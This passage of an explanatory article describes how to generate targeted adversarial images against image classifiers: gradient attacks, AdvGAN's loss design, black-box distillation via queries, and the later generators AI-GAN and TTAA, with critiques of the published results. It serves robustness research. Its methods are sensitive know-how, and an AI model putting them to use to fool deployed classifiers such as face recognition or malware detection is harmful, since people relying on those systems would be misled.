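# Targeted adversarial images from conditional GANs: visual realism, target success and transfer to unseen models

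## What is a targeted adversarial image, and which three goals does it have to meet?

A targeted adversarial image is a picture altered so that an image classifier assigns it a wrong class chosen in advance. For example, the classifier might label a photo of a dog "airplane", while people still see a dog. The attacker usually wants the image to meet three goals. It should look normal to people (realism), the classifier should output the chosen class (target success), and the same image should work on classifiers the attacker has never been able to inspect (transfer). These goals conflict, and much of the research is about how much of one an attacker has to give up to get more of another.

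Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and computer scientists at universities and companies such as Google have studied it since. They mostly build attacks to estimate how robust a classifier would be in real use. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection as systems where robustness matters. The early attacks computed each altered image separately. Many later ones train a generator, a neural network that learns from a large set of photos and then produces an adversarial image in one forward pass.

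### From logits to a label

A classifier takes in the colour values of an image and computes one score for every class it knows. In ImageNet, the photo collection behind most of this research, there are usually 1,000 classes. The raw scores, called logits, can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the logits for dog, cat and airplane are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label, written C(x), is the class with the highest probability, which is dog in this example. If the airplane logit rises from 0 to 3, the probability of airplane becomes about 0.67 and the label changes to airplane. A targeted attack must cause this kind of change by altering only the picture.

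*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines a targeted adversarial example as an image x′ that is close to an original image x but that the classifier C assigns to a chosen class t, so that C(x′) = t. The class t must differ from the correct label of x, written C\*(x). An untargeted example can be given any incorrect label, so it only needs C(x′) ≠ C\*(x).

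Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, but the reverse is often false. The difference matters most when many classes are similar. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make a classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. To get more interesting errors, they targeted the class to which the classifier gave the lowest probability for each image. The choice of target also affects how hard the attack is. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which was used.

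### What a budget of 8/255 or 16/255 allows

The word "close" in these definitions needs a measure. The most common one is the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single colour value:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

The attacker fixes an upper limit ε on this distance, the perturbation budget. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets each of these numbers move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the full range, and 16/255 doubles that. Here is what the two budgets permit for one orange-pink pixel (values cannot go above 255):

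| Channel | Original value | Allowed at 8/255 | Allowed at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 200 | 192–208 | 184–216 |
| Green | 120 | 112–128 | 104–136 |
| Blue | 150 | 142–158 | 134–166 |

The budget doesn't limit how many pixels change, and most attacks change nearly all of them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why so many small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The increase is therefore larger for images with more values, even though no single value changes by more than ε. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, weights that average 0.01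 in size and a budget of 8/255, the sum shifts by about 47. Random noise of the same strength does much less damage because its effects on the sum mostly cancel out.

L∞ only approximates what people notice. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and they leave finding a better one to future work. L∞ is still roughly right at small values. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below in their later experiments because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

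### The one-step attack and its iterated form

The simplest attacks use the classifier's own gradients. Let J(x, t) be the cross-entropy loss for the target class, which equals −log p(t|x), so that a low loss means a high probability for the target. The gradient of J with respect to the image shows, for each colour value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the full budget in the direction that lowers it:

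x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t))

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method in its untargeted form. That version uses a plus sign and replaces t with the true class, so it pushes the image away from the correct answer.

One large step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image changes. The iterated form takes many steps of a smaller size α and computes a new gradient each time:

x′₀ = x,  x′ₙ₊₁ = Clip { x′ₙ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(x′ₙ, t)) }

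The clipping function keeps each colour value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. Mądry and colleagues treat this method as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), the name most researchers now use, and start it from random points inside the budget. With a budget of 16, Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps that each changed a colour value by 1. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, uses 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, which suggests that reaching a chosen class takes much more work.

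### Surrogates, victims and transfer

Both formulas need the gradient, which the attacker can compute only with the classifier's architecture and weights. Researchers call this white-box access, and owners of commercial systems rarely grant it. An attacker without it can build the image on a surrogate model, one that the attacker can inspect, and then submit it to the victim model, the one under attack. If the image also succeeds there, it transfers. In some other attacks on closed models, the attacker sends the victim many queries and learns from its answers, but a pure transfer attack builds the image without querying the victim.

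That transfer happens at all surprised people at first. Different classifiers, with different designs and different training photos, often misclassify the same adversarial image. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define the targeted case as follows: the surrogate gives the clean image its correct label, the surrogate gives the altered image the label t, and the victim gives the altered image the label t as well. (They call the victim the "target model", an unfortunate overlap with the target class.)

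Success rates can mislead because researchers calculate them differently. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 photos. On the surrogate, 500 reach the target class, and 100 of those also reach it on the victim, but none of the other photos do. Gu and colleagues would divide by the 500 that worked on the surrogate and get 20%, while Wang and colleagues would divide by all 1,000 and get 10%. The target success rate is the second kind of figure, the share of all attacked images that a model assigns to the chosen class.

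### GANs and the two meanings of "conditional"

Many generators for adversarial images descend from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way to produce new images that resemble a training set. The word "adversarial" here refers to a contest between two networks and has nothing to do with misleading a classifier. The generator G turns random noise z into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. The two networks train against each other on one objective:

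min_G max_D  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term is high when D gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when D gives generated images a probability near 0. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise the total and adjusting G to lower it. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In theory, training ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, and D can do no better than output ½ for every image. In practice, D rejects the poor early images so easily that the second term gives G almost no gradient. The usual remedy is to train G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

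Unlike a plain GAN, a conditional GAN gives control over what it generates, but the term has two senses. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, Mirza and Osindero (2014) used a class label as the condition. They fed the label to both the generator and the discriminator along with the usual inputs, and after training on handwritten digits they could make the generator produce a chosen digit, such as a 7. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) used a whole image as the condition. Their generator can turn an outline drawing into a photo, for example, and their discriminator judges the drawing and the photo as a pair. They also added a loss term that keeps the output close to a known correct answer. When they supplied random noise as well, the generator learned to ignore it, so the output depended almost entirely on the input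 image.

Researchers on adversarial images use "conditional" in both senses, often without specifying which. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced AdvGAN in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. They call it a "conditional adversarial network" because its generator takes the photo to be altered as input. The target class is a constant in the training loss. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, also call their generator conditional, but for a different reason. It takes the target class as a second input, so one network can aim at many classes. They train it without a discriminator, so strictly speaking it is not a GAN. Gu and colleagues use only the second sense in their survey, so they list AdvGAN under "unconditional generation". It is less confusing to call generators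 trained for one class "single-target" and those that take the class as an input "multi-target".

### Why the three goals conflict

The conflict between realism and success is the easiest to see. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that a larger ε makes an error more likely and the change easier for a person to detect. Kurakin and colleagues measured this for the untargeted one-step attack on 50,000 ImageNet photos. Even the smallest values of ε halved the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and fell to almost zero at 128, where people could not recognise the pictures either.

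With white-box access and a careful attack, though, this conflict nearly disappears. Carlini and Wagner could make one ImageNet classifier err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see. Requiring transfer makes realism hard to achieve, which is probably why 16/255, a fairly generous perturbation budget, has become common in transfer research.

Increasing success on the surrogate can also reduce transfer. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the untargeted one-step attack misled its surrogate on 49.2% of images and a second network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. The iterated attack misled the surrogate on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%, because the extra steps fitted the images to the surrogate's peculiarities. The drop between models can be much larger when the attack has to produce a chosen class. A targeted attack called SU succeeded on every image on the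 surrogate but on only 0.9% of images on a vision transformer, a classifier with a very different architecture.

These failures are a problem for anyone who wants to know how safe a classifier is, because attacks can only ever give an upper bound on robustness, as Carlini and Wagner stress. An attack that works within some budget proves that the model is vulnerable at that budget. An attack that fails may just be a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues express the same idea as a min-max problem:

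min_θ E [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part, the attack, looks for the allowed change δ that does the most harm to a model with weights θ. The outer part, adversarial training, adjusts the weights so that even the worst δ does little harm. Their results show how much the estimate of robustness depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, their hardened network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% against the weaker black-box and transfer attacks.

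Outsiders who cannot see inside a system cannot run white-box attacks on it, so transfer attacks are one of the few tests available to them. Yang and colleagues conclude that if the available targeted attacks transfer poorly, testers will overestimate how robust the model is.

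## How does a GAN learn to produce targeted adversarial images?

A generator learns to produce targeted adversarial images by minimising a training loss that is high when the classifier doesn't assign the image to the chosen class. The loss also has to penalise visible changes, or the generator could turn every photo into a picture of the target. AdvGAN, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2018, uses a GAN discriminator to supply part of that penalty. Two Google researchers had trained a similar network without a discriminator a year earlier, and the flaws in its images may explain why adding one seemed worthwhile.

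### A forerunner without a discriminator

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained neural networks that take in a photo x and return an altered version x′. They compared this to artistic style transfer, where one pass through a trained network had already replaced a slow gradient procedure for every picture. Each of their networks aims at one target class t and learns by minimising

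β · L₂(x′, x) + L₂(f(x′), r(f(x), t))

Here L₂ measures how far apart two lists of numbers are, using their squared differences. The first term keeps the new image near the original. The second pushes the classifier's probabilities, f(x′), towards a desired list r. To make that list, Baluja and Fischer take the probabilities for the original photo, raise the target to 1.5 times the highest of them, and rescale everything to add up to 1. Suppose the classifier gives dog 0.67, cat 0.24 and airplane 0.09, and the target is airplane. The desired list is then about 0.35, 0.13 and 0.52. Dog stays ahead of cat because they reasoned that the image needs less change if only one class has to move up the ranking. The training photos don't need labels, because the desired list is computed from the classifier's own outputs.

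They first tried this on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, with a separate network for each target digit. The weight β set the trade-off between realism and success. One design reached the target on 69.1% of images with β = 0.010, 84.1% with 0.005 and 95.9% with 0.001, but the original digits became harder to recognise as β fell.

The attacks transferred badly. One set of networks succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier used in training, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four other digit classifiers. One of those four had the same architecture as the first and differed only in its random starting weights, yet the success rate against it was just 15.7%. Training against three classifiers at once raised success on the two that were still unseen, from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%.

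On ImageNet, some of the networks rebuilt the whole photo. They reached their targets on 56.6% to 92.1% of 1,000 photos, but they lost fine detail, and two of the three designs tended to leave checkerboard patterns. Other networks only added a perturbation. These preserved the photo better, but they added nearly the same pattern whatever the photo showed. One of them put part of a soccer ball in the lower-left corner of each image. The two that targeted "volcano" had success rates of 0.2% and 0.0%. Baluja and Fischer suggested that a GAN discriminator might make the images more realistic.

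### AdvGAN's three losses

Xiao and colleagues describe their work as independent of Baluja and Fischer's, but AdvGAN includes the discriminator that Baluja and Fischer proposed. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* treats the discriminator as the main difference between AdvGAN and the earlier perturbation networks.

AdvGAN's generator G takes a photo x and outputs a perturbation G(x) with the same dimensions. The adversarial image is x + G(x). During training, the discriminator D estimates whether this image is a real photo, and the classifier f computes its logits. Training uses three losses, one based on D's output, one on f's logits and one on the magnitude of the perturbation.

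The GAN loss is the usual one, with the altered photo in place of an image made from noise:

L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]

AdvGAN's discriminator D receives only one image at a time, unlike the discriminator of Isola and colleagues. It can therefore check whether an image looks like a real photo, but not whether it still resembles the particular photo it came from.

The target loss measures how far the classifier is from the chosen class t:

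L_adv = E[ℓ(x + G(x), t)]

Cross-entropy would work as ℓ, but in their experiments Xiao and colleagues used a loss from Carlini and Wagner. If zᵢ is the logit of class i for the altered photo, then

ℓ = max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t , 0 )

This loss is the gap between the target class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and it falls to zero once the target scores highest. A more general version has a confidence setting, κ, that can require the target to lead by a certain margin. AdvGAN sets κ to zero, so a larger margin doesn't reduce the loss any further.

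The hinge loss limits the size of the perturbation:

L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

‖G(x)‖₂ is the L2 norm of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. There is no penalty below the limit c, and above it the penalty grows steadily. This differs from an L∞ budget, which limits the largest change to any single value. With colour values from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 2 could mean that 40,000 values change by 0.01 each, which few people would notice, or that four values change from 0 to 1.

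The full objective is a weighted sum:

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

The weights α and β set how much realism and perturbation size matter relative to attack success. Xiao and colleagues don't report the values they used for α, β or c. They ran their comparisons under L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They don't explain how the generator stays within these budgets, though clipping the perturbation would be enough.

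Researchers still use this method. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) adopts AdvGAN's loss definitions, and *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) restates the GAN loss with D and 1 − D swapped.

### One training iteration

Training repeats a short cycle over many batches of photos:

1. The generator receives a batch (128 photos in AdvGAN's experiments) and outputs a perturbation for each photo. The program adds each perturbation to its photo.
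2. The discriminator scores the originals and the altered photos. The optimiser changes its weights to move the first scores towards 1 and the second towards 0.
3. The altered photos pass through the discriminator and the classifier, and the program computes the three losses.
4. The gradient of the weighted sum flows back through both networks into the generator. The optimiser changes only the generator's weights, and the classifier stays as it was.

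For the GAN part, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, a common variant that makes training more stable.

The fourth step uses the same gradient of the target loss as the one-step attack. The one-step attack uses it to change a single photo, while AdvGAN uses it to update the generator's weights, which affects how the generator perturbs every later photo. After enough batches, the generator can perturb a new photo without computing any gradient. The attacker no longer needs the discriminator once training is finished. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs access to the classifier's internals during training but no access to the classifier afterward.

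### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses the dog photo again, with "airplane" as the target, c = 2, α = 1 and β = 0.5. It assumes the generator could produce any of four perturbations. The GAN column leaves out log D(x), which the generator can't influence.

| Perturbation | ‖G(x)‖₂ | Logits: dog, cat, airplane | L_adv | D(x + G(x)) | log(1 − D) | L_hinge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
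| None | 0 | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Small | 2.0 | 1.5, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.51 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Medium | 2.2 | 1.1, 0.7, 1.6 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.43 | 0.2 | −0.33 |
| Large | 5.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 6.0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 3.0 | 1.45 |

With no perturbation, the image is still a real photo, so the discriminator can do no better than chance and the hinge loss is zero. Only the target loss pushes the generator to change the image. The large perturbation puts the airplane class far ahead, but the extra lead doesn't reduce the target loss any further, and the visible damage raises both other losses. The medium perturbation has the lowest total loss, so training favours it.

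The perturbation also slightly exceeds the limit of 2, because the hinge loss penalises going over the limit but doesn't prevent it. Once airplane is the top class, the target loss no longer affects training. The other two losses both favour a smaller change, so further training would shrink the perturbation until airplane barely beats dog. An image that one classifier only just labels as airplane may well get a different label from another, so this setting probably doesn't favour transfer.

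The weights affect which image the generator learns to produce. If α rises from 1 to 5, the four totals become −1.47, −2.25, −2.05 and 1.24. The small perturbation now has the lowest total, so the generator is trained towards a more convincing picture, although the classifier still labels it "dog" and the attack fails.

### Success on small images, and what each loss added

The published results cover three MNIST classifiers, which Xiao and colleagues call A, B and C, and two CIFAR-10 classifiers. When the generator trained directly on the classifier it was to attack, it reached the target on 97.1% to 98.3% of the MNIST images. The rate was 94.7% on ResNet-32, a 32-layer network for CIFAR-10, and 99.3% on a larger network called Wide ResNet-34. (Success fell to between 5.6% and 29.5% on versions of these models hardened by adversarial training.)

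To see what the parts of the loss contributed, they removed some of them on MNIST and kept the budget at 0.3:

| Loss | Success |
|---|---|
| L_adv + ‖G(x)‖₂ | 86.2% |
| L_adv + L_hinge | 91.1% |
| Full AdvGAN loss | 98.3% |

The first row replaces the hinge with a plain penalty on the norm. Xiao and colleagues say this resembles Baluja and Fischer's objective, though it lacks the reranked list of probabilities. The invented example above illustrates why such a penalty could hurt. A plain norm penalizes every change, however small, so the four perturbations would have losses of 2.0, 2.3, 2.2 and 5.0, and leaving the photo alone would give the lowest loss. With the hinge, the losses are 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 3.0, and the medium perturbation has the lowest.

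The last row is harder to explain, because the discriminator is there to make images look real, yet adding it raised success by 7.2 percentage points. Perhaps it steers the generator towards changes that also work better on the classifier, or perhaps the weights were tuned better in some of the three versions than in others. We can't tell which, because Xiao and colleagues give a single figure for each loss, with no repeated runs, on what seems to be one digit classifier (the 98.3% matches their result for model C). They also measured only success, so the comparison doesn't show whether the discriminator made the images more realistic.

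### Speed

AdvGAN's clearest advantage over optimising each image separately is speed. Xiao and colleagues report that it produces 1,000 adversarial images in less than 0.01 seconds. The one-step gradient attack took 0.06 seconds, and the optimisation attack took more than three hours, or roughly 11 seconds per image.

These times exclude training, and Xiao and colleagues don't say how long that took. Baluja and Fischer needed hours to train their ImageNet networks, compared with weeks for the classifier itself. A generator is therefore likely to be slower for a handful of images, but it is worth training when someone needs a very large number of them, for example for adversarial training.

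The GAN's speed advantage is also much smaller over faster gradient attacks than over the one that takes three hours. If one gradient step on 1,000 images takes 0.06 seconds, 20 steps should take a little over a second and 300 steps about 18 seconds.

### Copying a classifier the attacker can't inspect

All of this requires the classifier's gradients during training. For a black-box classifier b, which only returns outputs, Xiao and colleagues first train a network of their own to imitate it. This is called distillation. The copy f learns by minimising

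E[H(f(x), b(x))]

where H is the cross-entropy between the two outputs. The attacker submits ordinary images to b, records the answers, trains f to reproduce them, and then trains the AdvGAN generator against f. The images for this step don't overlap with b's own training data. Xiao and colleagues call this version static distillation, because the copy stays fixed once the generator starts to learn.

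A static copy f is trained to match the black box b only on ordinary images. The generator is trained to produce unusual images that f assigns to the target class, and it can easily produce some that exploit errors specific to f. The black box may classify those images completely differently.

Dynamic distillation corrects the copy as these errors appear. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train the generator and the discriminator for a while against the current copy.
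2. Send the generator's new adversarial images to the black box, and retrain the copy on the answers as well as on the original images.

The second step minimises

E[H(f(x), b(x))] + E[H(f(x + G(x)), b(x + G(x)))]

If the generator has found an image that the copy labels "airplane" and the black box labels "dog", the copy learns to answer "dog" too. The generator then has to find something better. The table compares the target success rates that Xiao and colleagues obtained with each method:

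| Classifier under attack | Generator trained on it directly | Dynamic distillation | Static distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST model A | 97.9% | 93.4% | 30.7% |
| MNIST model B | 97.1% | 90.1% | 66.6% |
| MNIST model C | 98.3% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 | 94.7% | 78.5% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet-34 | 99.3% | 81.8% | 13.3% |

The gain is largest on CIFAR-10, where success on ResNet-32 rose from 10.3% to 78.5%. On MNIST, the gain depends on the model. Xiao and colleagues compare "above 90%" with 30%, but the 30% comes from model A, which had the worst static result of the three models. Static distillation did fairly well on model C, possibly because the attacker's copy happened to have the same architecture.

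Both methods need the black-box model's outputs to train the copy, so neither is a pure transfer attack. Dynamic distillation also queries the black box with adversarial images and trains the copy on the outputs. By the end of training, the copy has been corrected on much the same kind of image that the attacker will use. The 78.5% success rate therefore depends on access to the victim model's outputs and shouldn't be compared with success rates on models the attacker never queried.

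Xiao and colleagues don't report how many queries they made. The number matters because the owner of a commercial system can charge for queries, limit them or look for suspicious patterns. The owner can also return only the top label, which would give the copy much less to learn from than a full list of probabilities. Once trained, though, the generator can attack new photos without more queries.

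### A hundred photos and 500 human choices

For larger images, Xiao and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google. They took 100 photos (299 by 299 pixels) from the development set of a 2017 attack competition and gave each a random incorrect class as its target. All 100 attacks succeeded. With only 100 photos, though, an attack with a true success rate of 97% would still succeed on all of them about one time in twenty.

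Each AdvGAN generator handles only one target class, a limit that *AI-GAN* (2020) criticises in earlier generative attacks. A hundred targets drawn at random from 1,000 classes would include about 95 different classes, so AdvGAN would seem to need about 95 generators. Xiao and colleagues don't say how many they trained.

Xiao and colleagues used the same 100 photos to test realism. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw an original and its AdvGAN version side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to pick the more realistic one. Fifty workers made 500 choices, about five per pair, and picked the AdvGAN version 49.4% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the researchers concluded that the AdvGAN images were about as realistic as the originals.

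The result is less precise than it looks. They give a margin of ±1.96 percentage points, but the usual 95% margin for 500 independent choices is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

The figures are therefore compatible with anything from about 45% to 54%. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which has the same lead researcher and nearly the same procedure, also reports ±1.96. That figure fits its sample size much better, because 93 workers made 2,740 choices. The attack in that study, stAdv, moves pixels slightly instead of recolouring them and has no discriminator. Workers picked its images 47.01% of the time, which is within the range for AdvGAN's smaller study.

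A bigger problem is the perturbation budget of only 0.01. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, this lets each value move by about 2.5 of the 255 steps, a third of what a budget of 8/255 permits. People would probably miss a change that small whatever method produced it.

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, tested gradient-based attacks in a similar way, with pairs of images on screen for three seconds. None of these attacks involved a discriminator:

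| Attack | Average L∞ change | Altered image chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.054 | 50.6% |
| Iterated gradient attack | 0.051 | 49.7% |
| Iterated gradient attack, larger budget | 0.21 | 35.5% |
| Iterated gradient attack, largest budget | 0.347 | 33.2% |

(The main text of the paper swaps the first two percentages, which makes no difference here.) The first two attacks changed the images about five times as much as AdvGAN's limit allowed, and workers still couldn't tell them from the originals. The studies used different photos and workers, so this isn't a strict comparison, but it suggests that AdvGAN's small limit is enough to explain its 49.4%. The last two rows show that such a test can detect damage when the damage is visible. AdvGAN's study had no deliberately damaged images to confirm that its workers were paying attention.

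Results can also differ widely between kinds of image even when the average is near 50%. For the iterated attack at 0.051, Bhattad and colleagues found that workers chose the altered picture 75% of the time for the class "merganser" (a duck) and 27% for "photocopier".

To isolate the discriminator's effect, AdvGAN's study would have needed to compare its images with those from a generator trained without a discriminator, under the same perturbation budget. A larger budget, such as 16/255, would have made a better test because the perturbations might then have been visible to people.

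## What does the discriminator contribute, and why did later attacks drop it?

A realism discriminator clearly helps when nothing else tightly limits how far the generator can alter a photo. Most later targeted generators use a fixed L∞ budget, however, and there is little evidence that a discriminator makes the images look better under that constraint. Several research groups left it out, but many of them kept the word "discriminator" for networks that do something else, so the change is easy to miss.

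### Three different networks called "discriminator"

AdvGAN's discriminator learns to tell real photos from altered ones. Xiao and colleagues draw the real photos from the altered photo's original class. If the generator is altering a photo of a dog so that a classifier labels it "airplane", the discriminator compares the result with real photos of dogs, which pulls the image back towards the class the attacker wants it to leave.

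Other researchers use the word for a frozen classifier. In *NAG* (2017), the classifier that the attacker wants to mislead takes the place of the GAN's discriminator, and only the generator learns. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) also calls a pretrained classifier the discriminator, although it outputs a probability for each class and never estimates whether an image is real. TTP, a targeted attack by Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, uses a frozen network too. Its generator learns to alter photos so that the network's outputs resemble its outputs for real pictures of the target class. These "discriminators" are surrogate models under another name. (M3D, by Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, stretches the word further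 and applies it to two surrogates that keep training so as to disagree with each other.)

A third kind does train against the generator, as in an ordinary GAN, but its "real" examples are pictures of the target class. The main example is TTAA, which Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2023. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who ran the 2026 benchmark.) The table shows what each network does to a dog photo when the target is "airplane":

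| Network | Learns during the attack's training? | Pushes the altered dog photo towards |
|---|---|---|
| Realism discriminator (AdvGAN) | Yes | An ordinary photo of a dog |
| Frozen surrogate classifier (TTP) | No | The classifier's usual response to airplanes |
| Target-class discriminator (TTAA) | Yes | The internal features of real airplane photos |

The realism discriminator would give an unaltered dog photo a perfect score. TTAA's discriminator would instead score a photo of an airplane highly, so something else has to keep the dog recognisable.

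### AI-GAN's two-headed discriminator

*AI-GAN* keeps the realism discriminator and gives it a second task. Its generator takes a photo x and a target class t, chosen at random during training, and outputs a perturbation G(x, t), so one generator can target every class. The generator's encoder, which condenses the photo into features, is pretrained without labels to make the rest of the training easier.

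The altered photo goes to the classifier under attack, f, which stays fixed, and to the discriminator, which has two outputs, or heads. The realism head estimates whether the image is real or perturbed. The class head is trained to predict the correct label y, so its output for an altered dog photo should be "dog".

The class head also trains on adversarial images from a built-in attacker. This attacker uses PGD and is untargeted, according to the longer version of the paper, *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021). This adversarial training makes the class head harder to mislead.

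With x_pert for the generator's image and x_adv for the attacker's, the discriminator D learns by maximising the sum of three terms:

L_S = E[log P_D(real | x)] + E[log P_D(perturbed | x_pert)]

L_C(adv) = E[log P_D(y | x_adv)]

L_C(pert) = E[log P_D(y | x_pert)]

The generator maximises

E[log P_f(t | x_pert)] + E[log P_D(t | x_pert)] − L_S

The first term rewards the generator when the classifier under attack outputs the target class, and the second when the discriminator's class head does. Subtracting L_S rewards the generator for passing altered photos off as real. Suppose the target is airplane, and the class head gives an altered dog photo a probability of 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for airplane. The discriminator's term is then log 0.7, or −0.36, and the generator's is log 0.1, or −2.30. Training pushes the generator to raise the airplane probability and the discriminator to raise the dog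 probability.

The generator thus has to mislead two classifiers, one of which keeps learning to resist it. That should make the attack stronger, and *AI-GAN* also attributes steadier training to the attacker. So half of this discriminator has little to do with realism. AI-GAN also lacks AdvGAN's hinge loss and relies instead on L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the colour photos.

On MNIST, AI-GAN made two classifiers predict the target class for 99.14% and 98.50% of images. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 95.39% of images against ResNet-32 and 95.84% against Wide ResNet-34, where the rates for individual target classes ranged from 88.91% to 98.91%. It averaged 87.76% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photos with 100 classes. In all these tests, the generator had trained on the classifier it attacked, so the figures don't measure transfer.

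*AI-GAN* compares these rates with AdvGAN's, but its two CIFAR-10 figures for AdvGAN are in the wrong columns:

| Classifier | AI-GAN | AdvGAN, as *AI-GAN* reports it | AdvGAN, as Xiao and colleagues report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 95.39% | 99.30% | 94.7% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | 95.84% | 94.70% | 99.3% |

With the misplaced figures corrected, AI-GAN leads AdvGAN by 0.7 percentage points on ResNet-32 and trails by 3.5 on Wide ResNet-34. As printed, the figures show it trailing by 3.9 on ResNet-32 and leading by 1.1 on Wide ResNet-34. The claim that AI-GAN does better "in most cases" still holds after the correction, because it also leads on both MNIST classifiers, though by only 1.2 and 0.2 points. AdvGAN has the higher average on CIFAR-10 either way. AI-GAN's main advantage is that it uses one generator for all ten target classes, while AdvGAN needs a separate generator for each.

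*AI-GAN* doesn't report results with the realism head, the class head or the attacker removed, so we can't tell from its high success rates whether a realism discriminator is useful.

### TTAA's label and feature discriminators

TTAA has two discriminators, but only one of them learns. The label discriminator is a frozen ImageNet classifier. The attacker passes an altered photo and a real picture of the target class through it and compares the two lists of probabilities, p and q, with a loss that is zero when they match:

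L_label = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Its value depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared, so TTAA adds the values for both orders.

The feature discriminator is a small network with four convolutional layers. Its input is a feature map, the output of one of the classifier's middle layers, and it estimates the probability that this map came from a real picture of the target class. If r_adv is the altered photo's feature map and r_t is the target picture's, the generator and the feature discriminator D minimise these losses:

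L_feature = −log D(r_adv)

L_D = −log D(r_t) − log(1 − D(r_adv))

(When Wang and colleagues write out the second loss in full, they swap its two terms, which would train the discriminator to give the wrong answers. Their algorithm has the version above.)

The generator minimises L_label + L_feature, and Wang and colleagues argue that it needs both terms. Matching the final probabilities moves the image towards the target label but leaves much of the original class intact, which reduces transfer. Features from the middle layers are more similar across different networks, but matching them alone may not produce the target label.

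TTAA also removes random squares from the perturbation during training, so that the attack can't depend on one small region. Neither loss compares the result with the original photo, so only clipping the perturbation to a limit of 16/255 prevents the generator from covering the photo with the target.

Wang and colleagues trained generators for three targets (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog), with 1,300 pictures of each target and 50,000 other photos. They tested on 10,000 more photos and averaged over the targets. Here are some of the target success rates on classifiers that the generator hadn't trained on, next to those of TTP and DRA, a gradient-based attack:

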